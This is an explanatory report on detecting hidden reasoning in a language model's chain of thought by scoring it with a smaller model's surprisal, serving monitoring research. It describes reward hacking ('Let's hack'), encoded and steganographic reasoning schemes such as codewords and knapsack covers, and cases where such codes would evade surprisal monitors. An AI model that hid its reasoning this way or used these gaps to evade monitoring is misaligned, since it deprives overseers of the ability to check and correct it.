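# Using a smaller model's surprise to detect hidden reasoning in a larger model's chain of thought

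## What a chain of thought can hide, and why use a second model to read it

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, to catch misbehaviour, but this works only if the text shows the reasoning that matters. One proposed check uses a second language model that is smaller than the first or trained differently. The second model gives each word in the text a probability based on the words before it. Unusually low probabilities may mean that the text depends on something the second model lacks, such as a step that the first model never wrote down or a code that only the first model uses. Few researchers have tried this on reasoning text, so much of the case for it rests on related work.

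### How models come to write out their reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model to do this by having it predict the next token across an enormous quantity of mostly human writing. Anyone who can run a model can also feed it a passage that another model wrote and see the probability it gives each token, based on the tokens before it.

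Chains of thought began as a prompting trick, when users found that models answered better if told to think step by step. Developers now train reasoning models to write at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and the training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one such run in detail. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program compared the final answers with the known ones or ran the code against test cases. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It also rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between designated tags, but no reward depended on the content of that reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American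 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. This kind of training reinforces any text that helps produce a right answer, whether or not a person can follow it.

### Why developers read it

Rewarding a model for correct answers, regardless of its reasoning, is useful for safety because it puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look acceptable, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The reasoning can therefore contain what a finished answer would leave out, including an intent to misbehave, and models that exploit flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,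 2026) reports that using a language model to watch for such passages is now common, but that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

Korbak and colleagues expect hard reasoning to show up in the text because of the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Results move up the stack and across to later tokens, but they can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the token the model writes. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack has room for must therefore use the text as working memory. They add that humans can understand this text by default, because models learn from human writing to use words much as people do.

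Both halves of this argument have gaps, which the paper acknowledges. A model can do a short calculation within its layers without writing anything down. Models often write such steps down even when they don't need to, but training could change this. Tokens that serve as working memory also need not mean what a human reader would take them to mean. The paper calls the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile and recommends monitoring as an addition to other safety methods.

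### Four kinds of hidden reasoning, and language drift

In this report, the generator is the model that writes the reasoning, the predictor is the model that scores it, and a trace is a single chain of thought. A detector might look for several things in a trace, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Skipped reasoning is computation that happens in the generator's activations, the internal numbers that pass between its layers, and is never written down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". They found activity inside the model that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento" instead. The answer therefore depended partly on an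 intermediate step that the model never wrote down, alongside some more direct association between Dallas and Austin. An unwritten step would be more worrying if a coding model used it to decide where to put a backdoor. The room for unwritten steps is also growing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6 Astra can do a much wider range of tasks with no chain of thought.

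Encoded reasoning is written out in the chain of thought, but in a form that outsiders can't read and that isn't disguised as ordinary text. Suppose a generator has to add 1, 1, 1 and 2, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 3. The running totals are 1, 2, 0 and 2. If it writes "lamp" for 0, "river" for 1 and "stone" for 2, its trace reads "river stone lamp stone". A reader without the code can see that the trace is odd but can't tell what it means.

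Steganography is hiding a message so that onlookers do not suspect there is one. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has inside innocent-looking text. For example, to pass on the digits 1011, it could write four sentences of sound gardening advice and put a line break after the first, third and fourth. The model does not use the line breaks to compute anything.

In steganographic reasoning, the model combines the two skills by computing step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. *NEST*, a study of how well models can do this when prompted, explains that the model must compute an intermediate result and embed it in a cover text that answers an unrelated question, both within one pass through the network. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) gives the clearest example.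 Its cover text is about a knapsack problem, in which the model tries several ways of packing weighted items and keeps the best. Because the choice of which packings to try is more or less arbitrary, the model can record a number from another calculation by including or leaving out the first few items. It can then read that number when it writes the next packing.

Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, out of nine models that received this scheme in their prompt, made it work. It tracked a hidden two-valued state over 24 steps and gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without written reasoning and 50% for guessing. Schulz and colleagues also trained other models on the knapsack task and then altered one hidden value partway through. The later values followed the error, which is good evidence that those models were computing with the hidden record and not just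 copying down results worked out internally. Prompting and reinforcement learning both failed when the cover was ordinary prose. The models got the first few hidden values right and the rest no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues interpret those first few values as messaging, since the models had probably computed them internally before writing them down. They also report that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model.

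A detector will also encounter language drift, in which a model's reasoning moves away from ordinary human language during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy of these behaviours, also lists clipped, ungrammatical sentences, jargon and invented languages. Drift can make a trace hard to follow without hiding anything; a reader who knew both languages could have followed much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore classify drift as a failure of readability, and steganography as a failure of the text to reflect the actual computation.

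Usage in the literature is not settled. The taxonomy uses "encoded reasoning" broadly enough to include information hidden inside readable text, while Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, use "steganographic" for reasoning that Schulz and colleagues would call encoded. The underlying distinction still matters in practice. Skaf and colleagues note that when developers train a model not to mention some misbehaviour and the misbehaviour continues, the reasoning behind it may have moved into the activations or into a code within the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction for readers of the trace, to whom the information may be either absent or present but illegible. A better reader could help with illegible text, but if the information is absent,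 it could at best find where something is missing.

### Surprise as a signal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token was to the predictor. It rises by one bit each time the token's probability halves, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 64 has 6 bits.

Take a question that prices a crate of 24 apples at 48 dollars and asks what Ann pays for six. One trace works out that an apple costs two dollars and then continues "She pays twelve dollars." Another trace skips the unit price and goes straight to that sentence. With invented probabilities, a small predictor might score the sentence like this:

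| Token | Probability, step written | Surprisal (bits) | Probability, step skipped | Surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| pays | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| twelve | 1/2 | 1 | 1/64 | 6 |
| dollars | nearly 1 | about 0 | nearly 1 | about 0 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The predictor's surprise at the sentence is about 5 bits in one case and 10 in the other, and the word "twelve" accounts for the whole difference. The method is based on the idea that text should be harder to predict when it carries information the predictor lacks. Ivanova, Wong and colleagues proposed using this idea to detect skipped reasoning in *Efficiently Detecting Hidden Reasoning with a Small Predictor Model*, and tested it on programming traces from which they had cut pieces. They meant it to supplement ordinary monitors, which look for suspicious content. A run of surprising tokens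 would be a sign that content may be missing and that the monitor's verdict deserves less trust.

In the toy example, a stronger predictor would do the division itself and assign a high probability to "twelve" in both traces, so the gap appears only if the predictor is weak enough to need the missing step. The gap is also harder to detect in a longer trace, because the extra 5 bits raise the average by 1 bit per token over five tokens but by only 0.005 over a thousand.

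By the same reasoning, surprisal should detect some of the other things a trace can hide better than others. These expectations follow from the definitions, not from measurements. Encoded reasoning such as "river stone lamp stone" should have high surprisal at almost every token. A message in line breaks should add surprisal only where a break falls in an unlikely place. In the knapsack scheme, the predictor has little basis for rating one packing as more likely than another, so a packing that records a hidden number may have no higher surprisal than one the model picked at random. More generally, if a code affects only choices between options that the predictor rated as equally likely, every option has the same surprisal and the score cannot reveal the code. Language drift can cause false positives, because a switch into Chinese halfway through an English sentence raises surprisal even when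 nothing is hidden.

### Why the generator's own probabilities will not do

The generator computes a probability for every token it writes, so a check that used those probabilities would need almost no extra computation. But they already reflect the hidden material, so a model's own text will generally look typical when measured with them. For example, a generator that uses "river" for 1 will give "river" a high probability whenever the running total is 1. At a probability of 0.9, the word's surprise is about 0.15 bits, while a predictor without the code might give it a probability of 1 in 4,096, which is 12 bits. Skipped steps raise the same difficulty, since the internal activity for Texas that leads Claude to write "Austin" also makes Claude assign "Austin" a high probability.

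*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) gives a more general reason to use a second model. It argues that steganography creates an asymmetry between readers who can decode the hidden content and readers who cannot, and that an observer can infer this asymmetry by comparing what the two kinds of reader can do with the text. A predictor is useful here because it cannot decode the hidden content. It would lose much of its value if it had learned the generator's code, perhaps by training on the generator's output. A small model also takes little enough compute to run on every trace, and developers have less reason to fear that it is itself scheming. But it lacks much legitimate knowledge too, so surprisal alone does not distinguish an advanced theorem from a secret code.

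Classical methods for detecting steganography need a known distribution of innocent signals to compare against, and the same paper argues that nobody can obtain one for the reasoning of language models. This objection also applies to surprisal scores. A surprisal of 2 bits per token means little without scores from ordinary traces, and whoever collects those traces has to assume that they hide nothing.

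## How the surprise score is computed

To score a trace, a developer needs only its text and a predictor that outputs token probabilities. The basic calculation doesn't use the generator's internals, so an outside auditor with a copy of the trace could do it too.

### From a trace to a number

The developer places the trace after the prompt, cuts the combined text into tokens and runs the predictor over it once. At each position the calculation keeps just one of the predictor's probabilities, the one for the token that actually comes next in the trace. If q stands for the predictor's probabilities, then

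surprisal = −log q(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

A base-2 logarithm gives bits and a natural logarithm gives nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Logarithms are a practical necessity here. The probability of a whole trace is the product of its token probabilities, which for a few thousand tokens is too small for a computer to store in the usual way, while the logarithms simply add up. The score for the trace is either the mean or its exponential:

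mean surprisal = total surprisal of the trace's tokens ÷ number of tokens

perplexity = exp(mean surprisal in nats)

Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would give the same mean surprise per token. In the apple example above, the sentence averaged 1 bit per token with the unit price stated and 2 bits without it, so the perplexities are 2 and 4. Mean surprise and perplexity always rank two traces in the same order. They can rank groups of traces differently, because perplexity grows exponentially with mean surprise and a few extreme traces can dominate a group's average. Ivanova and colleagues averaged perplexities across traces, using the open-weight model QwQ-32B to score the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

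Finally, the developer compares the score with a threshold. Ivanova and colleagues suggest flagging a trace if its score is more than, say, three standard deviations from the baseline mean. If baseline scores followed a bell curve, about one ordinary trace in 740 would score that far above the mean by chance.

### Tokenizers, prompts and cost

The generator and the predictor often use different tokenizers. In that case, the developer has to convert the trace back into plain text and tokenize it again with the predictor's tokenizer. The mean surprisal per token then depends on how many tokens that tokenizer produces. For example, a total surprisal of 1,600 nats averages 0.8 nats per token over 2,000 tokens and 0.64 over 2,500.

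The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, a byte being about one letter of English:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × mean bits per token

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, though many papers treat it as neutral. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this by scoring text with untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. A larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary with the best score had about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two released tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text, again with untrained models. A developer should therefore score the baseline and the new traces with the same predictor, and rescore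 the baseline whenever the predictor changes.

The developer also has to decide whether the predictor sees the prompt. Without it, ordinary text can be very surprising to the predictor. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem, after a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is easy to predict from the request but hard to predict without it.

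Ivanova and colleagues scored their programming traces with and without the prompt in the predictor's input, counting only the reasoning tokens each time, and found no meaningful difference. This surprised them, and they had no good explanation. One possibility is that reasoning models tend to begin by restating the task, which would supply most of the information missing when the prompt is left out. A restatement would help less when the prompt is a long document, so including the prompt seems the safer default. Neither version included the secret instruction to add a backdoor, which would have made the planning of the backdoor easier to predict and weakened the signal.

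Computing the surprise score takes little compute because the smaller model only has to read text, not write it. A model that writes 2,000 tokens has to run 2,000 times in sequence, since each token depends on the ones before it. When the text already exists, the model can process all positions together in one forward pass. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used one such pass to look for wrong answers, on the theory that these would be surprising to a second model. Methods that required a model to write additional answers used 10 to 100 times as much compute per question.

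Those methods could also be much better. On grade-school arithmetic problems, checking whether the two models gave the same answer had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.62 for perplexity. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The score takes little compute, which is a reason to run it on every trace and send the flagged ones to a better detector.

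In some systems, the score may require no extra computation. Many developers speed up a large model with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the draft model has then already computed the probabilities. They caution that a draft model trained to imitate the large one may share its hidden reasoning patterns.

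### What the average adds together

Suppose that at some position the generator picks its next token with probabilities p. Token v then appears a fraction p(v) of the time, and each time it has a surprisal of −log q(v). The average surprisal at that position, with Σ meaning a sum over the vocabulary, is

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

This quantity is the cross-entropy. Adding and subtracting Σ p(v) log p(v) splits it in two:

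−Σ p(v) log q(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The first term on the right is the generator's entropy, which measures how uncertain its next token is given everything it has computed. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between generator and predictor, which is zero when their probabilities match and positive otherwise. The same split holds for whole traces, because both sides add up over positions. Franca and Tong (2026) use this split in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* to criticise the common practice of grading one model's writing by its perplexity under another.

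An example shows why the split matters. Suppose a generator has four equally likely next words, and the predictor also gives each of them a probability of one quarter. The entropy is 2 bits and the divergence is zero. Now suppose the generator is certain of its next word, and the predictor gives that word a probability of one quarter. The entropy is zero and the divergence is 2 bits. The average surprisal is 2 bits in both cases, but the generator has information that the predictor lacks only in the second case.

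The equation describes averages, so the surprisal of a single trace can be above or below the value it gives. Entropy also depends on the sampling settings. If a developer changes them to favour likelier tokens, surprisal will generally fall even though the model hasn't changed. The divergence grows with any difference between the two models, including greater skill at algebra or a tendency to use different connecting words.

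### Correcting for free choice

Several corrections are meant to remove the entropy and leave the mismatch. The invented cases below show how they differ, with all figures except the ranks in bits. The generator's distribution over the first word of the sentence has the same entropy as the predictor's. The generator gives "river" a probability of 0.9, and "twelve" and "wait" probabilities close to 1.

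| Token | Predictor's probabilities | Surprisal | Minus generator's surprisal | Minus predictor's expected surprisal | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary first word of a sentence | 64 words, equally likely | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "twelve", with the unit price left out | 64 amounts, equally likely | 6 | about 6 | 0 | 1 |
| "wait", before correcting a mistake | 63/64 for "so", 1/64 for "wait" | 6 | about 6 | 5.9 | 2 |
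| "river", as a codeword | 1/4,096 for "river", the rest split evenly among 64 words | 12 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 65 |

Subtracting the generator's surprisal from the smaller model's gives a score whose average is the divergence, as the derivation requires. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) gives the more general result that when two models score the same data, the entropy of the data appears in both scores and cancels in the difference. The generator's probabilities are a poor detector alone, but their dependence on the hidden material is an advantage in this subtraction.

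In principle, the difference could reveal a code that uses only choices the predictor rates as equally likely, such as the knapsack packings. The generator's own surprisal is high if it picks a packing at random, but not if it picks one to record a number. However, an innocent habit, such as always trying the heaviest item first, would produce the same difference. Computing the difference also requires the generator's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get. If the two models use different tokenizers, their total surprisals have to be compared over stretches of text instead of single tokens.

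**Subtracting the predictor's expected surprisal.** A developer without the generator's probabilities can use the predictor's uncertainty as a stand-in. Before the next token appears, the predictor's own probabilities imply an expected surprisal of

H = −Σ q(v) log q(v)

*When Less is More* (2026) averages the surprisal minus H over a passage in order to detect machine-written text. Ai (2026), in *Mean-Field Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also divides by the spread that the predictor's probabilities imply:

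normalised surprisal = (surprisal − H) / √V, where V = Σ q(v) [−log q(v) − H]²

Ai subtracts H for the reason shown in the first row of the table. Many words can start a sentence, so a high surprisal there is weak evidence of a difference between the models. Dividing by √V then adjusts for surprisal varying more at some positions than at others. In the table, "wait" is 7.9 standard deviations above expectation and "river" is 64. In the first two rows, V is zero and the formula is undefined, so a program needs a rule for such cases.

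Ai used the small model Qwen3-8B to score reasoning traces from the much larger Qwen3-Max, but not to detect hidden reasoning. The paper treats tokens with high normalised surprisal as clues that lead the larger model to better answers. A monitor using the same score would flag these helpful tokens along with any codewords.

The correction also makes skipped steps much harder to detect, as the second row shows. Without the unit price, the predictor can't predict which amount is coming, so its expected surprisal is as high as the observed surprisal, and subtracting it removes the evidence. On average, the corrected score equals the divergence plus the generator's entropy minus the predictor's, so it understates the mismatch whenever the predictor's entropy is higher. This seems to be common. *Shorthand for Thought* (2026) used Qwen3-30B-A3B to rescore traces by QwQ-32B, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's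 entropy was higher than QwQ-32B's for every kind of token.

**Dividing by cross-perplexity.** Hans and colleagues designed Binoculars to tell machine-written text from human writing. It uses a scoring model with probabilities q and a similar companion model with probabilities r:

log cross-perplexity = mean over positions of −Σ r(v) log q(v)

Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

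The denominator is the average surprisal the scoring model would give if the companion had chosen each next token. Machine text tends to score low because it is at least about as predictable as the companion's choices would be. A GPT-4 passage about the capybara had a log perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, but its Binoculars score of 0.73 was below the 0.901 cut-off, so the detector correctly classed it as machine-written. Across many kinds of document, the detector identified over 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. Hans and colleagues report results at this low false-positive rate because AUC is often a poor guide to how a detector performs there.

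We already know that a machine wrote the chain of thought, so a monitor would instead look for high scores, which mean that the text is more surprising than a second model's choices would have been in the same place. The two scoring models must share a tokenizer. Like the previous correction, the ratio fails when neither model can work out the price of the apples, because "twelve" then gets a score of 1.

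*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), another detector of machine-written text, is similar to Binoculars but subtracts the cross-entropy instead of dividing by it, as *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) points out. It then divides the result by a spread calculated for the whole passage. Both the cross-entropy and the spread can be computed exactly by summing over the vocabulary at each token, without generating alternative text. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) found in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* that leaving out the division by the spread had a negligible effect on detection. They tested a whole-passage spread, so the result does not settle whether Ai's token-by-token version helps.

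Wang and colleagues also found that both detectors do much worse on text written in response to an instruction that isn't in the detector's input. They compared text that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote with and without an instruction. The surprisal hardly changed, but the cross-entropy fell because the predictions of the detector's two models became more certain or more similar. Scores for machine text therefore moved towards those for human text. On this evidence, the ratio only partly solves the capybara problem, though Hans and colleagues present it as a solution.

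Detection also works poorly on short texts. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) tested 14 detector set-ups, including versions of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on social-media posts about disasters. The AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, and at a setting meant to keep false alarms low, the best set-up caught 3.6% of the machine-written posts. These results concern authorship, not hidden reasoning, but they suggest that a threshold chosen for one kind of text may not work on another.

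The rank of a token is one plus the number of tokens that the predictor gave a higher probability. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, use rank to choose traces for training smaller models. They note that a token can have a low probability and still be among the predictor's highest-ranked tokens. In their simulation, text in a less common but familiar style had an average rank of 4.3, compared with 11.6 for text from an unfamiliar source, although the average token probabilities were close, at 0.10 and 0.08.

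Rank removes the effect of having many good options, so the first word of the sentence gets a rank of 1. But "twelve" does too, and "wait" gets a rank of 2 even though the predictor was almost certain of a different word. A very unlikely token can have a rank in the tens of thousands and dominate the average, so Yang and colleagues cap ranks at 100. Their measure, which divides total rank by total surprisal, had an average correlation of 0.86 with how well the smaller models did after training. Without the cap, the correlation fell to 0.70.

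These comparisons don't identify a single best score. Raw surprisal is high where the unit price is missing, but it is also high wherever several continuations are plausible, and corrections that use only the predictor's probabilities remove both effects. When the generator's probabilities are available, subtracting the generator's surprisal from the predictor's has the strongest theoretical support.

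### Why a low score can also be a warning

A trace that scores below the threshold can still be unusual, because its surprisal can be too low. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 runs, and an observer who saw it would suspect a different coin. Its mean surprisal is 0.15 bits per toss, whereas ordinary runs contain about ten tails and have a mean near 0.47 bits.

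*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test based on the typical set, the region where a model's samples nearly always land. Ordinary data should fall in this set, which does not always include the most probable data. The test checks whether the likelihoods of new inputs resemble those of known ones, so unusually high likelihood counts as a deviation, as does unusually low likelihood.

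The problem first became prominent with image models, which sometimes gave higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind they were trained on. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, and models trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced both results with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token.

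Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain this with the same split into entropy and divergence. House numbers are simpler than photographs of animals, so they have lower entropy, which can outweigh the larger divergence. This would also explain why the failure occurs in only one direction, with the simpler set getting the higher likelihood. Other researchers attribute the failure to poor model fit or a reliance on low-level image features, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem consider several of these explanations complementary to their own.

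Repetitive text can also get a low surprise score, even when it is nonsense. Franca and Tong wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. The output is nonsense and is identical every time. Its perplexity was 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web pages. On a collection of news sentences, a cycle of 64 tokens had a perplexity of 29.4, much lower than the real sentences' 56.9. After one pass through the list, a predictor can get the rest right by copying.

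A chain of thought could score low because the generator is stuck in a loop, reciting memorised text, or writing stock phrases while it reasons in its activations. A monitor should therefore have a lower threshold as well as an upper one. Using both still leaves a gap that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identify in typicality tests. Suppose that ordinary traces average 0.8 nats per token, of which 0.7 is entropy and 0.1 is divergence. A trace in very formulaic prose with a code mixed in might have an entropy of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.6. It would also average 0.8, so neither threshold would flag it.

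### Looking for short bursts

Averaging surprise over a whole trace dilutes hidden material that takes up only a small part of it. Suppose a 2,000-token trace would ordinarily average 0.8 nats per token, but the model replaces twenty of its tokens with codewords at 8 nats each. Each replacement adds 7.2 nats, for a total of 144, which raises the mean by only 0.072 nats. If the means of ordinary traces have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, this increase is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

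A monitor can instead average over short windows. Five of the codewords in a window of 50 tokens add 36 nats and raise that window's mean by 0.72, ten times the 0.072 rise across the whole trace. If ordinary windows have a standard deviation of 0.2, that is a rise of 3.6 standard deviations. This works only if the codewords cluster. If they were spread evenly, there would be one for every two windows, and the average window would rise by only 0.072.

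Using windows causes more false alarms, because the trace contains 40 of them and an innocent passage in any one could cross the threshold. If window scores follow a bell curve, a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the mean gives each window a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If the windows are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the trace is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. Bringing the rate for the whole trace back to 0.1% requires a rate of about one in 40,000 per window, and so a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations. The window with five codewords would then typically score below the threshold, and it would need six to reach it.

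Surprisals do not follow a bell curve, since most tokens are easy to predict and a few are very hard. The scores of neighbouring windows aren't independent either, especially if the windows overlap. A developer can avoid assuming a bell curve or independence by recording the highest window score in each baseline trace and setting the threshold from those scores.

Ai's method for finding clues offers another way to search. It marks every token whose normalised surprisal exceeds a fixed level and counts the marks around each position, weighting nearby tokens more heavily. A very improbable token counts no more than a moderately improbable one, so a rare name or typing error can't trigger a detection on its own.

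## How surprising ordinary reasoning is, and how often the alarm would be false

Judging whether a trace is surprising requires knowing what ordinary traces score. Yang and colleagues collected the most useful figures while looking for good training data. They gave 11 reasoning models the same 5,000 competition-style maths problems, had each model work through the set three times, and scored the traces with five predictors of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They didn't check the traces for hidden reasoning, so these are ordinary only in the sense that nobody has a particular reason to suspect them.

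### What eleven models score

The table shows the results with Qwen-2.5-7B as the predictor. The perplexities follow from the mean surprisals.

| Generator | Parameters (billions) | Mean surprisal (nats per token) | Perplexity | Mean length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magistral-Small | 24 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 10,993 |
| Nemotron-Super | 49 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 8,798 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 8 | 0.65 | 1.9 | 10,474 |
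| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 4 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 13,146 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 30 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 10,887 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 235 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 12,571 |
| QwQ-32B | 32 | 0.82 | 2.3 | 9,070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 0.83 | 2.3 | 12,078 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 | 1.13 | 3.1 | 3,643 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 1.24 | 3.4 | 2,552 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 1.36 | 3.9 | 3,823 |

The generator's size explains little of this variation. The three Qwen-3 "Thinking" models range from 4 to 235 billion parameters, but their scores differ by only 0.05 nats. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small are nearly the same size, but their scores differ by 0.80 nats. DeepSeek-R1, by far the largest of the eleven models, scores well below GPT-OSS-20B, which is about a thirtieth of its size.

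The other predictors gave different levels of surprisal but ranked the generators in almost the same order. Mean surprisal ranged from 0.41 to 1.28 nats under Qwen-3-14B (perplexities of 1.5 to 3.6), from 0.45 to 1.32 under Qwen-3-4B (1.6 to 3.7), from 0.61 to 1.45 under Qwen-2.5-3B (1.8 to 4.3) and from 0.67 to 1.53 under LLaMA-3.1-8B (2.0 to 4.6). The order changed only under LLaMA-3.1-8B, where DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are close together, swapped places. Nemotron-Super is built on a LLaMA model, but it did not rank as more predictable under the LLaMA predictor than under the others. So the differences between generators seem to come mainly from how each one writes.

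Yang and colleagues give a token-by-token example of GPT-OSS-20B's style, again scored by Qwen-2.5-7B. The passage begins "Check no extra trick: cross product magnitude?"

| Token | Rank | Surprisal (nats) | Probability, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check | 153 | 7.28 | 1 in 1,450 |
| no | 504 | 9.62 | 1 in 15,000 |
| extra | 18 | 4.91 | 1 in 140 |
| trick | 1,414 | 10.69 | 1 in 44,000 |
| : | 13 | 4.50 | 1 in 90 |
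| cross | 20 | 4.78 | 1 in 120 |
| product | 1 | 0.24 | 4 in 5 |
| magnitude | 6 | 3.84 | 1 in 47 |

These eight tokens average 5.7 nats, as much as one would expect from a code, but the passage just means "check that there is no extra trick". Yang and colleagues chose it as an illustration, and its average is far above the model's own average of 1.36. In their contrasting passage from Nemotron-Super, which begins "But the problem doesn't mention the height of", every token after the first was the predictor's top choice.

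The three models with the highest mean surprisal per token also wrote the shortest traces. Multiplying mean surprisal by mean length gives a rough total of 5,200 nats for a GPT-OSS-20B trace, 6,100 for Magistral-Small and 10,000 for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS-20B's average is high partly because it leaves out predictable words that would lower it. This makes skipped reasoning harder to detect, because terse writing and omitted steps both produce short traces with high surprisal per token.

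Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) ran into a similar problem with *SAGE*, a method for training models to reason in more varied ways. They wanted to detect when a model had taken a different route to the answer, but surprisal responded mostly to rare wording and uncommon numbers. They warn that it can be high even when a model has only rephrased the same reasoning.

Setting a threshold on one model's traces and applying it to another's is therefore risky. Suppose a developer uses Qwen-3-8B as the baseline and sets the threshold three standard deviations above its mean. The published tables give averages but not the spread between traces, so this example assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The threshold is then about 0.95 nats, and one in 740 Qwen-3-8B traces exceeds it. With the same spread, about one in nine DeepSeek-R1 traces and nearly every GPT-OSS-20B trace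 would exceed it. Switching between two ordinary models from the same developer, from Qwen-3-8B to QwQ-32B, raises perplexity by 19%, which is close to the shift of about 20% that Ivanova and colleagues measured for scheming traces.

### How training can make reasoning stranger

Even a baseline from the right model can go out of date, because further training changes how the model writes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in the October preprint *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give the first formal account of when this happens. They measure language drift with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as before, but with human language as the generator and the model as the predictor. They compute it over each chain of thought together with its answer, and average it over prompts. Nobody can calculate the probabilities of such texts under human language, so Sullivan and Koller treat them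 as fixed but unknown.

The paper's first theorem is that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers puts no limit on how far the chain of thought can drift from human language. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write. Moving towards that model never lowers the reward, because the reward doesn't depend on the chain of thought. The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked examples, does limit drift. The examples include the reasoning, so a model that moved too far from human language would fit them worse.

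According to the third theorem, whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some higher cap allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers at the frontier can't make chains of thought easier to monitor without harming performance. Their conclusion seems stronger than the theorem supports, because the definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes get answers wrong, so a model that always answered correctly would have infinite drift even if it reasoned in perfect English.

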